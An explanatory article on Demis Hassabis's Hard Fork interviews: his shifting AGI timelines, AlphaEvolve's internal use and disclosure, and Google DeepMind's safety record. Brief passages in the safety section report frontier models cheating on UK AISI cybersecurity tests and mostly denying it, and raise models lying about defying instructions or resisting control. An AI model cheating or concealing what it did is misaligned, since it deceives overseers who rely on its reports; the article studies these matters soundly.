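# Demis Hassabis on Hard Fork: AGI around 2030, safety and the speed of the AI race

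## When did Hassabis appear on Hard Fork, and what was discussed?

Demis Hassabis gave three interviews to Hard Fork, a weekly New York Times technology podcast, between February 2024 and November 2025. Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded the London company DeepMind in 2010. According to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026), he did so because he believed that human-level AI was achievable and that people should build it safely and deliberately. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Hassabis ran what became Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he moved from chief executive to chair. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on AlphaFold, a program that predicts proteins' three-dimensional shapes.

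Hard Fork's hosts were Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at the Times, and Casey Newton, founder of the newsletter Platformer. Newton recalled in *What was Hard Fork?* (2026) that they pitched the show in 2021 expecting to cover cryptocurrency. The first episodes came out in the fall of 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI soon became the main subject. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were regular guests, and Newton writes that he and Roose asked them from the beginning how they planned to build their systems safely. The show ended in September 2026, and NPR (2026) announced that month that the two hosts were taking a new show, Machine Gods, to public radio.

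In the May 2025 episode, both hosts disclosed connections to companies that compete with Google in AI. Roose said his employer was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright violations in the training of AI systems, and Newton said his boyfriend (by 2026 his fiancé) worked at Anthropic. Google has also invested in Anthropic, so Newton's connection was not only to a rival of Hassabis's company.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, comes up repeatedly in the conversations. Hassabis defines it as a system that can do everything the human brain can do, while others in the industry use a less demanding definition. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini is Google's family of general-purpose models, first announced in December 2023, which take in text, images, audio, video and computer code. The chatbot app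 that runs on them is also called Gemini. Hassabis's own position shifted from one interview to the next, which is easiest to see in how well the Gemini models were doing.

### February 2024

The first interview came out on Friday 23 February 2024 and took up nearly all of a 57-minute episode. Google was then trying to catch up with OpenAI. Newton had first spoken to Hassabis at the Gemini launch in December 2023, when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. Newton's Platformer article *Google unveils Gemini* described the planned Bard Advanced as a possible answer to ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid subscription.

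The conversation began with two new Google products, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma. According to the summary service Shortform's digest of the episode, Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, enough for a very long book or an entire film, and Google had tested it with ten million. Gemma was a smaller model that developers could download and run themselves, even on a laptop.

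The hosts then spent nearly three minutes on whether companies should release models openly or keep them closed. Hassabis discussed the same question that week with another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel. He favoured openness for specialised systems such as AlphaFold. But he had not heard a clear answer on how to stop bad actors from misusing frontier models, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) reported in *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*.

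By the time the episode appeared, Google had temporarily suspended Gemini's ability to produce images of people, after much criticism of pictures it had generated of people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. According to Hard Fork's episode notes (2024), the hosts recorded the interview on the Wednesday, before the suspension. They asked about the images for about a minute and a half but could not ask about the suspension. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Hassabis replied that the tool should do what its users want and that the failure had been a dumb one. Mowshowitz thought the answer was generic, though probably sincere. He also noted that the hosts asked about image generation but not about the chatbot's other behaviour.

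According to the timed YouTube chapter list for Hard Fork's *Demis Hassabis on Chatbots to AGI* (2024), 21 of the interview's roughly 49 minutes went to AGI and its possible consequences. The hosts asked about AGI itself, how society should prepare for it, and Hassabis's p(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He declined to give a number. They spent longer, more than seven minutes, on whether AI would further concentrate power. Science and curing diseases, the uses of AI that Hassabis most likes to talk about, took a little over three minutes.

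Mowshowitz called the interview inessential, made up mostly of answers that Hassabis had presumably given many times, and much preferred Patel's more technical interview. Mowshowitz was judging as a specialist, whereas Hard Fork is made for general listeners. If he is right, listeners can learn Hassabis's settled public position from the February episode, but not much about how he would respond to an unfamiliar challenge.

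### May 2025

The second interview took place at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, the day after the keynote of Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. The Times published the interview on 23 May 2025. Hassabis had spoken in the keynote and in an on-stage conversation with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin joined as a surprise guest.

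The podcast app Metacast has a full, machine-generated transcript of Hard Fork's *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis on Living in an A.I. Future* (2025). It has no speaker labels and many errors, such as "Asabas" for Hassabis and, at one point, "AlphaFile" for AlphaFold. Hassabis's answers are still easy to identify, but it is harder to tell whether Roose or Newton is asking a question, except where one addresses the other by name.

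Before Hassabis joined them, the hosts discussed the keynote. Google had announced that the Gemini app had 400 million monthly users, fewer than ChatGPT but far more than most other chatbots, and that Gemini's output in tokens had grown fiftyfold in a year. The hosts found the app's user count more meaningful than Google's figure of 1.5 billion people a month who saw AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of search results. People have to seek out the app, whereas Google shows them the Overviews automatically. One host recalled how insecure the company had seemed two years earlier, when it was still pushing Bard, and compared it now to a team that knows it will reach the playoffs.

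Roose went further and suggested that Google was becoming "AGI-pilled", slang for believing that AGI is real and close. He said people at the company used to chuckle when asked about AGI and treated it as the business of DeepMind in London. Newton only partly agreed, because he saw Google adding AI to its existing products, with little sign that it was rebuilding any of them from scratch. Investors were also lukewarm, and Google's share price slipped after the event.

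When the hosts asked Hassabis about the slang term, he thought it was maybe the right word. He said AI was becoming central to everything Google did, and that he sometimes described Google DeepMind as the "engine room" of the company. He used the same phrase again in an interview for Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026).

The hosts asked what DeepMind's role as Google's engine room meant for its staff. They gave the example of an engineer who joins DeepMind to build AGI, and is then asked by someone from Google to help with a shopping feature that lets people try on clothes virtually. Hassabis answered that staff sort themselves between research and product work, and he saw no need to move anyone from one to the other. He said Google is big enough to have product engineers for product work, and researchers who prefer core research can stay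 there. He added that many of them find it motivating to have billions of people use what they have made.

He had already argued that the two kinds of work support each other. He estimated that the general model is about 90% of what is behind an application, with some extra research or specialised data added. Researchers can then put what they learn from the application back into the model.

This assurance addresses individual assignments better than the lab's priorities. Even if a researcher never works on the shopping feature, Google's product calendar may still shape what the lab trains and when. Hassabis had also taken on considerable product responsibility by then. In April 2025 he put Josh Woodward, the head of Google Labs, in charge of the Gemini app, according to Semafor's *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*. He gave the hosts no figures for how Google DeepMind divided its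 people or computing power, so the only support for his assurance is his word.

He was more willing to admit that product work was hard. A designer has to plan for what the technology will be able to do in a year, when it might be twice as good, and so needs to understand it unusually deeply.

The hosts also raised the journalist Karen Hao's argument that companies could build small or narrow models, such as AlphaFold, instead of huge, energy-hungry general ones. Hassabis said that he wanted both, but that the small ones depend on the big ones. Google makes its efficient Flash models by distillation, in which a large "teacher" model is used to train a smaller one. His reply addresses the argument for small general models but applies less well to AlphaFold, which he praised as a kind of system that can tackle important scientific problems before AGI arrives.

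Much of the remaining discussion was about the arrival of AGI, safety and rivalry with China, but the hosts also asked about ordinary life. Hassabis advised students to keep up science, mathematics and even coding, to become expert with the newest AI tools, and to practise learning itself, because the only certainty was a great deal of change. He was wary of AI companions and said Google DeepMind had held back from making them for that reason. He would rather build an assistant that protects its owner's attention from social media algorithms. The hosts loved the idea and wondered how Google's advertising team would feel about it.

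The sharpest exchange in this part was about jobs. One host knew someone who had moved from a company with 75 people on data science tasks to a start-up where one person did them all, and asked what the other 74 were supposed to do. Hassabis expected the usual pattern over the next five to ten years, with some jobs disrupted and new, generally more interesting ones created. He suggested that the 74 might start their own companies, but did not say who would buy what those companies made. He said Google DeepMind had no plans to hire fewer engineers because coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks of many steps) could not yet work on their own. That was a reasonable description in May 2025, but it soon became outdated.

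Finally, the hosts reminded Hassabis that he had told them in 2024 the field needed to win over a doubtful public with concrete, clearly beneficial uses of AI. They had the impression that hostility had grown since then, perhaps because the big labs kept telling people that AI would eventually take their jobs. Hassabis replied that such uses take time to develop, and that a universal assistant might be one if it truly worked for its owner.

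### November 2025

Hassabis made his third appearance on 18 November 2025 in *Google's Gemini 3 Is Here*, a special episode outside the show's normal schedule. Roose and Newton interviewed him and Woodward together just before Google released Gemini 3. A machine-generated summary of the episode's segments, with timestamps, gives the gist of what the two executives said but seldom quotes them.

Gemini 3 Pro's test scores supported a widespread impression at the time that Google had recovered from its early stumbles. The model scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions across academic disciplines, up from 21.6% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic has since reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Heath (2025) wrote in *Demis Hassabis on Gemini 3, world models,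 and the AI bubble* that by all early accounts Gemini 3 Pro was the best at just about everything, and the Gemini app had passed 650 million monthly users, up from 400 million in May.

Google also put the model into its search engine on the day of release. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in his opening note to the launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, that the company had not done this with any earlier Gemini. The hosts took it as a sign that Google could run the model cheaply enough for an enormous audience, and the discussion of efficiency returned to distillation.

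Both executives pointed to Google's rate of progress and to the advantage of having Search, Maps, YouTube and Android to put Gemini into, but neither claimed that Google led the field. When companions came up again, both men avoided commenting on erotic ones. They described Gemini as a "super tool" and said they cared about how many tasks it helped people complete, which fits what Hassabis had said in May. Asked whether AI was a financial bubble, Hassabis found the question too binary. Some early investment rounds, worth billions for companies with hardly any product, looked like a bubble to him, but he saw real value still to come in robotics, games and drug discovery.

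Hassabis discussed AGI and its consequences for 21 minutes in the February 2024 interview. In November 2025 he discussed AGI for about a minute and a half, and said that Gemini 3 had not changed his estimate of when it would arrive. None of the segments in the summary is about safety.

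## Why did he expect AGI around 2030, and has the estimate held?

The 2030 date in the May 2025 interview came from a stage conversation the day before. In a round of quick questions at the end, Kantrowitz asked whether AGI would come before or after 2030. Sergey Brin said before, and Hassabis said just after. The Hard Fork hosts repeated this to Hassabis and added that Brin had accused him of sandbagging, which they explained as giving later estimates so that he could promise little and deliver more. They asked what Brin was seeing that Hassabis was not, since the two men presumably had the same information and plans.

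It is slightly unclear who made the joke. The Singju Post's transcript of the stage talk attributes "Stop sandbagging" to Hassabis, just after Brin's quip that he only has to ask for AGI while Hassabis has to deliver it. But the transcript's speaker labels are a weak reason to doubt the hosts, because it also attributes to Brin a remark about AI systems using tools that *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics* (Kantrowitz, 2025) attributes to Hassabis.

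Hassabis said that a guess just before 2030 and a guess just after it are not far apart. He said his own estimate had been pretty consistent since DeepMind began in 2010, when its founders thought of AGI as roughly a 20-year mission, and that "amazingly, we're on track". He described his estimate as a probability distribution, with most of the probability falling five to ten years after the interview. He attributed the spread to the difficulty of predicting anything precisely that far ahead, uncertainty about how many more breakthroughs AGI needs, and the definition of AGI, for which he has a high bar.

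The five-to-ten-year range Hassabis gave Hard Fork, counted from May 2025, runs from May 2030 to May 2035. His answer on stage, "around 2030", was at the early end of that range, more than two years before its midpoint in late 2032. The two answers are consistent only if he thought AGI was much more likely to arrive in the first years of the range than in the last.

The 20-year figure goes back to DeepMind's beginnings. McDowell (2026) reported for Stanford's business school that the company's 2010 pitch to venture capitalists was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In February 2024, Hassabis explained some of the thinking behind the 20-year figure to Patel, in *Demis Hassabis*. His co-founder Shane Legg, now Google DeepMind's chief scientist, had always thought in terms of curves of growing computing power, which he compared very loosely with the number of neurons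 and synapses in the brain. Hassabis said that by 2024 the largest models were at roughly the right order of magnitude. This kind of comparison can help estimate when the hardware might be sufficient, but not when someone will have the missing ideas.

### His bar for AGI

Hassabis told Hard Fork that his definition of AGI covers what the human brain can do "even theoretically". As he had explained on stage, this sets a higher bar than matching a typical person, who is expert in only a narrow slice of things. A machine that matched a typical person would still matter a great deal to the economy, and he suggested calling that milestone "typical human intelligence". He defines AGI by what the brain's architecture makes possible, as shown by the best that anyone has ever done with it. A system would have to show the range of Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie.

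One of the two gaps he named between the systems of May 2025 and this standard was invention. He said that solving a mathematical conjecture was "pretty good", but that it is much harder to come up with one as significant as the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. When one of the hosts raised the common complaint that language models can only return the statistical median of their training data, Hassabis answered with the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It was a new strategy in a game that people had played for centuries, though he granted that it was limited to that game. In a January 2025 interview with Kantrowitz, he had asked whether a system that could play Go at champion level could also have invented the game, and he thought the systems of the time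 were still far from that.

In February 2026 he turned the idea into a test. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes an "Einstein test" that would give an AI all of humanity's scientific knowledge from before 1901 and nothing later. The AI would pass if it worked out for itself what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect. This is more concrete than "true invention", but a failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1901 than today's models train on, so a model might fail because it had too little training data. The experimenters would also have to keep every later idea out of that data, including ideas in modern editions and translations of old works.

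The other gap was consistency, which Hassabis regards as part of generality because a system with obvious holes is not fully general. On stage, he suggested measuring it by how long it takes to find a flaw. In 2025 an ordinary user could find one in a chatbot within minutes, such as a high-school maths problem it got wrong or a simple game it could not play. With AGI, it should take a team of experts a couple of months to find an obvious hole.

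### Why he backs both scaling and new research

How soon these gaps close depends partly on whether scaling is enough. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power, and the strong version of the scaling hypothesis holds that this alone will produce general intelligence. Hassabis told Patel that this was an empirical question and nobody knew the answer. Large models had already surprised him by seeming to form abstract concepts without another algorithmic breakthrough, which five years earlier he would have said they needed. Even so, his "loose" bet was that AGI would need both scale and new ideas, and he said DeepMind split its effort about equally between the two. In the February 2024 episode of Hard Fork, he warned that current techniques might stop yielding progress without innovation of the kind that wins Nobel Prizes.

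Hassabis thought a tenfold increase in scale was about the most a lab should attempt between generations, because predictions of a model's performance tend to break down over several orders of magnitude and each new size needs adjustments to the training recipe. A lab can often predict a model's training loss (a measure of its prediction errors) before building it, but a lower loss does not always bring higher scores in mathematics and other abilities.

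New methods also work better on top of better models, which is his main reason for refusing to choose. The better a player's model of the game, the less searching it has to do. Traditional chess programs such as Deep Blue examined perhaps millions of positions for each move. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and similar games, examined tens of thousands, and a human grandmaster examines a few hundred. But search still adds a great deal. Hassabis said on stage that when his researchers turned off the "thinking" in AlphaGo and AlphaZero and used only the model's first idea, the programs lost more than 600 points on the Elo rating scale. Under the standard Elo formula, a player who is 600 points stronger is expected to score about 97% of the available points.

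When the hosts asked whether AGI would come through small improvements to each new model or through a sudden breakthrough, Hassabis said it could be both. He said that if AGI required another advance as big as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, he would back his own lab to make it.

His reply to Karen Hao's case for small, specialised models followed the same line. Besides the point about distillation, he thought start-ups could build many more such models by adding specialist knowledge to a general one. But anyone interested in AGI, he said, has to push on both sides. This last point is persuasive only to people who already want AGI. Hao was questioning whether the goal justifies the energy and money, and Hassabis offers someone who shares her doubt little beyond the fact that good small models currently come from large ones.

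His list of what was still missing for AGI changed over time. In February 2024 it included planning, search and lasting memory. By May 2025 Google had Deep Think, which runs several lines of reasoning in parallel and checks them against each other. He called it "maybe part of one" of the breakthroughs AGI needed. In the November 2025 episode of Hard Fork he mentioned world models, which learn how an environment behaves. In January 2026 the problem was continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. He told Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* that it "has not been cracked yet".

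In May 2025 and again in November, he said one or two breakthroughs were still needed, and Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026) gives the same number in its summary of the January conversation. Perhaps none of the needed breakthroughs happened in those eight months. Or "one or two" may have been a loose way of saying that something important was still missing, in which case we can't infer much about dates from it.

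### How the dates moved

Hassabis was vaguest in February 2024, when he gave Patel no specific numbers and said only that he would not be surprised by "AGI-like systems within the next decade". He gave the hosts of Hard Fork the same answer that week, adding that it could be sooner. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz that AGI was probably three to five years away. Four months later, in his second Hard Fork interview, he said five to ten years, and he kept to that range in November 2025.

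He became more definite in 2026. In April he told the podcaster Harry Stebbings that there was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, according to Versolexis's transcript. In May he spoke to Axios, and longform.social's *AGI could be here in three years, says DeepMind CEO* (2026) summarised his estimate as around 2030, with 2029 or even earlier possible. At Stanford in June he said three to five years, give or take one, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) in The Paper (澎湃新闻). In October he told Ben Cohen of The Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away. Hunt's *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (2026) also reports the change. According to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), he told Cohen that AGI would come soon and that his forecasts were moving closer to the present.

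| When he spoke | What he said | In calendar years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Would not be surprised by "AGI-like systems" within a decade | By early 2034 | Patel |
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | Early 2028 to early 2030 | Kantrowitz |
| May 2025 | Most of the probability in five to ten years | Mid-2030 to mid-2035 | Hard Fork |
| November 2025 | Still five to ten years | Late 2030 to late 2035 | Hard Fork |
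| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within five years | By spring 2031 | Versolexis |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, perhaps 2029 or sooner | About 2029 to 2030 | longform.social |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | Mid-2029 to mid-2031, or a year either side | 澎湃新闻 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Hunt |

Hassabis said "five to ten years" in both May and November 2025, which moved both ends of his range six months later. Six months is a small shift, but if a forecaster kept saying "five to ten years", the predicted date would never get any closer. Hassabis is aware of this problem. He repeated to Patel the old joke that 20-year projects are always 20 years away, but said that DeepMind's was an exception.

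The 2026 statements are different because the predicted dates themselves moved earlier. His May 2025 range of five to ten years would have left about three and a half to eight and a half years by October 2026, but he said two to three. The early end of the range had moved 19 months earlier, from May 2030 to October 2028, and the late end more than five and a half years earlier, from May 2035 to October 2029. So most of the change is in the longest he thinks AGI could plausibly take. He may not have meant "two to three years" as a full probability range, and a one-year window would be surprisingly narrow for someone who had stressed how uncertain the number of breakthroughs was.

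程 describes an estimate that steadily shortened from five to ten years, to three to five, to two to three. But Hassabis had already said three to five years in January 2025, before he said five to ten, and the October 2026 window falls entirely inside that earlier one. I find it hard to see this as the "pretty consistent" timeline he described to the hosts, except that 2030, the date implied by the 2010 plan, is never far from any of his estimates.

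By October 2026, Hassabis's new window for AGI fell entirely before 2030, in line with Brin's prediction. This does not prove that Brin was right about the sandbagging, because AI had advanced a great deal in the meantime.

澎湃新闻 points to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company Hassabis also runs, to explain what changed his mind. The company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and planned to start its first human trial by the end of the year. Its progress is weak support for a date. Success in drug design would show that specialised AI is useful, which Hassabis already believed, but it has little bearing on whether one system can do everything a brain can. A likelier clue is his remark in April, which 澎湃新闻 also reported, that computing power was then the biggest bottleneck, since a lab can buy more of it in a way that it can't buy a breakthrough.

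### How to tell whether the gaps have closed

In October 2026 Hassabis still saw both gaps. According to InternetUA's account of the Wall Street Journal interview, he said AGI would differ from current models by thinking consistently and proposing original ideas. He also gives little weight to high scores on fixed tests such as AIME, a mathematics competition, and SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. According to 程, he regards them as optimisation for narrow tasks. Even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would meet only the solving half of his example, because Riemann posed the question.

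The line between solving and inventing is less clear than his example suggests, because solving a hard problem often requires inventing a new concept or construction. He also wanted AI to pose a conjecture that mathematicians agree is important, and that agreement takes time. Riemann mentioned his hypothesis almost in passing, and David Hilbert put it on his list of problems for the new century 41 years later. If an AI posed an equally deep conjecture tomorrow, few people could confidently say so by 2029.

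Consistency is easier to measure, because a tester can ask several close variants of a question and count the system as right only if it gets them all. A system that scores 98% on single questions, with independent errors, would get all ten of ten variants right only about 82% of the time.

Hassabis's standard, that experts should need months to find an obvious flaw, is much stricter. If a team tried 1,000 questions a day for two months before finding one, the system would be failing on roughly one question in 60,000. Because experts looking for flaws would start with the system's weak spots, its failure rate on everyday questions would have to be even lower.

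### Dates and definitions

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, said in September 2026 that the AGI era had begun. A month later, Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away. 程 joked that the AGI next door had already arrived, so Hassabis's must belong to a different timeline.

The joke is close to the truth, because the two men could agree on what existing systems can do and still define AGI differently. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet that standard without being able to come up with relativity, and Hassabis would then call it an important milestone but not AGI. A looser definition does not explain why his dates have come closer, because he has kept the same one. In April 2026 he told Stebbings that AGI means all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and in October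 he was still asking for consistency and original ideas.

Hassabis's disagreement with Brin may also have been partly about definitions. Brin had said on stage that AGI was a kind of spectrum and not completely precise, and Kantrowitz asked both men about 2030 without defining the term. To find out whether they disagreed about the future, Kantrowitz would have had to ask about something specific, such as the year an AI would first pass a test like Einstein's.

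The comparison with Legg is more revealing, because he and Hassabis have worked together since 2010 and Legg specifies what he means by AGI. He gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an AI that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. That is close to what Hassabis calls typical human intelligence. Legg's date has also been stable, since Patel was already quoting 2028 as Legg's most likely year in February 2024. In May 2025 the two estimates were compatible, with Legg's lower standard met around 2028 and Hassabis's higher one between 2030 and 2035. By October 2026 Hassabis expected AI to meet the higher standard in late 2028 or 2029. If both are right, AI that can do what most people can do will arrive at most a year or so before AI that can do what Einstein did.

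## How did he answer the hosts' questions about safety?

In February 2024 the hosts asked Hassabis for his p(doom), and he refused to give a figure. He was dismayed by the state of the debate and pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, disagree about the danger. Hinton warns that AI could end humanity, while LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks such fears are badly misplaced. Hassabis took their disagreement as a sign that nobody knows how great the risk is, and said it was nonsense to put a probability on it. He was sure only that the risk was not zero, which he thought was reason enough to research it carefully and to start well before AGI was imminent. He hoped to have a better answer in five years.

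Mowshowitz thought this might be shrewd public relations, given how people react to any specific number, but a poor way for Hassabis to think about probabilities privately. He was disappointed that Hassabis would not say whether Hinton or LeCun had the better arguments, and doubted that the answer was fully genuine. He added that Hassabis had not won championships at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, by thinking like that. He also noted that Hassabis wanted to prepare even for a relatively small risk but did not say what would count as small.

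There is a reasonable case for refusing to give a p(doom) figure. People use the term for the probability of extinction, loss of human control or any great catastrophe, either by a certain date or at any time. Hassabis was also running one of the AI labs, so the probability depended partly on what he did next. Headlines would have repeated any figure he gave without these qualifications. He could also argue that the number would not change his plans much, since safety research should start now whether the risk is 2% or 20%.

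That last argument doesn't establish how long a lab should hold back a model or how much computing power it should devote to safety. Those decisions depend on the size of the risk, and "non-zero" covers both one in a million, which would hardly justify delaying a new medicine, and one in five, which would justify stopping altogether. Hassabis's own lab, Google DeepMind, does estimate narrower risks. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the lab described its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as "highly uncertain" because there is so little data. It argued that they were still worth attempting because even a rough figure helps show which scenarios deserve priority.

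Hassabis would not give a p(doom), but in the same week Patel asked him what would make him halt the training of Gemini 2. Hassabis said that one trigger might be a system that lied about defying its instructions, and that the lab would then ideally pause until it understood why. This is more useful than a p(doom) because testers can look for it, but he did not say how serious the lying would have to be. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. If that counts as the kind of lying he meant, much of the industry has already reached the point at which he might pause training.

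Hassabis hoped for a better answer in five years, which would be February 2029. Going by his October 2026 forecast, that could be just before AGI arrives or after.

### AlphaEvolve and the secrecy objection

In May 2025 the hosts could ask about a more specific case, AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to improve computer programs. Google DeepMind had announced it a week before the interview.

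A person starts by writing a program that works, however crudely, and marking the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The person also supplies an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeats the same cycle many times:

1. It picks an earlier program from its database, with a few others for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt.
2. A Gemini model responds with edits to the code.
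3. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program through the evaluator. It can begin with easy tests, so that it drops failures cheaply.
4. The promising programs go back into the database, where they can become the starting point for another round.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with edits as mutations and the evaluator as the test of fitness.

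Hassabis said on the show that the smaller model, Gemini Flash, generates possibilities and the larger one, Gemini Pro, critiques them and decides which are most promising. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the roles a little differently. Both models propose programs, with Flash producing many quickly and Pro making occasional, better suggestions. The evaluator scores the programs, though users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to capture in code, such as simplicity.

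AlphaEvolve can try strange ideas because the evaluator filters out the bad ones. One host had noticed that the system seemed to benefit from hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Hassabis agreed and said that in this case it could be called imagination. But the method only works where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and coding.

One of the hosts had spoken to someone in AI safety who found AlphaEvolve fascinating but worried about how Google had introduced it. Google had used it to improve its own systems for months before telling the public. If AI was starting to help build better AI, would Google also keep AGI to itself for a while?

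Hassabis replied that AlphaEvolve was a "very nascent self-improvement thing". He said it still had a human in the loop and took a few percentage points off existing tasks, without a step change. He described a trade-off between testing a system carefully in private and releasing it to get criticism from academics and others. Google also gave some outsiders early access, sometimes including government safety institutes.

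The host pressed him, saying that beyond testing AlphaEvolve, Google had used it to make its data centres and AI training more efficient, and that the safety person wanted companies to form good habits before the systems became something like AGI. Hassabis repeated that AlphaEvolve posed no AGI-type risk, but admitted that he did not know the details of how it had been handled. He said it had a long way to go before Google could use it in its "main branch", at which point it would become more serious. For now, it was "sort of separate" from Gemini, he said.

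Google had waited longer than the host suggested. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that one of the system's discoveries had been in production for over a year. The discovery, a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The rule is only a few lines of code, which engineers can read and check, so Hassabis was right that using it carried little risk.

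The word "separate" is harder to defend. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a low-level program that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google was already using the improvement in production, and Novikov and colleagues call it a case in which Gemini "optimizes its own training process". Hassabis may have meant that AlphaEvolve was not a component of the Gemini models, which is true. But a listener could easily have concluded, wrongly, that it had nothing to do with how Google built them.

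The same figures support him that the effect was far too small to be an intelligence explosion. If making the kernel 23% faster saved 1% of training time, the kernel took up only about 5% of that time, which is the most that any further speedup could have saved. It would take 69 successive cuts of 1% to halve the training time, and each would probably be harder to find than the last.

The objector had not claimed otherwise, though. The worry was about habits, and Hassabis's point about careful testing before release does not address it, because Google was already relying on what AlphaEvolve produced. A company also has a commercial reason to keep such a tool from its rivals, and that reason will be much stronger for AGI. Hassabis deserves credit for admitting that he did not know the details. But if the head of the lab did not know how it had decided when to disclose a self-improvement tool,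 the lab probably had no firm rule for such decisions.

The academic criticism he valued was also hard to get at that point. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* reported in May 2025 that Google had not released AlphaEvolve to outside researchers. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote the same in his notes on the system. Google was planning early access for selected academics, and Google Cloud later offered AlphaEvolve to business customers.

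A year after the interview, AlphaEvolve was "a core component of our infrastructure", according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), and the company regularly used it in designing its next AI chips. By Hassabis's own standard, the matter had become more serious. Google had also begun to report on how far AI was speeding up AI research. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), it found no significant acceleration of the whole process, although it was automating some parts while keeping humans involved. This is much closer to what the safety person had asked for. But Google was judging its own work, and a report on one model does not commit the company to telling the public when it starts using a more powerful system internally.

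### Has talk of safety faded?

The hosts then asked Hassabis more broadly whether he was paying enough attention to AI's risks and was as committed to safety as he had been three or four years earlier. They said that everyone seemed to talk about the risks when AI systems were weaker, but that now the models were improving, they heard about safety "less and less", including at the previous day's keynote.

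"We're just as committed as we've ever been," Hassabis said. He said DeepMind's founders had planned for success from the beginning, including for the risks it would bring. He also said Google had robust red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, before and after launch. He did not explain why people were talking about safety less.

Hassabis said that five or ten years earlier he might have preferred to keep AI in research labs and work on it with academics. He now believed that releasing early systems had been useful overall, because some problems only show up when millions of people use a system. A company might have 100 or 1,000 testers, far fewer than the tens of millions of people who use a released system.

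The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. If 1,000 testers each have 100 conversations, the chance that any of them will see it is only about 10%. If ten million users have one conversation each, about ten of them will. Gemini's historically absurd images in February 2024 were a fault of this kind, which users found after release.

But this only works when users can recognise a fault and it does little harm the first time it appears. It helps much less with a model that conceals what it is doing, or one that gives someone the missing step for a biological weapon. Hassabis partly accepted this, saying that labs also need to know as much as possible in advance, and that the previous two or three years had been good for learning because the systems were not yet very powerful or risky. His argument therefore becomes less convincing as models become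 more capable, and he did not say at what point a lab should stop relying on it.

### Google's record

Google's publications offer one way to test his claim of unchanged commitment. In February 2024 he told Patel that Google DeepMind was working on a safety framework and would talk about it publicly that year. It did so that May, when it published the Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google revised it in February 2025 and again that September, when it added harmful manipulation as a risk and expanded its treatment of models that might resist human control.

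Google did less well with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish the model card, which describes a model's testing and limitations. The card was only six pages long and gave few details of the safety tests. Google explained the delay by saying that the March version was experimental. Hassabis told the hosts only weeks later, in May, that Google was as committed as ever, but they did not mention the episode in their questions about safety.

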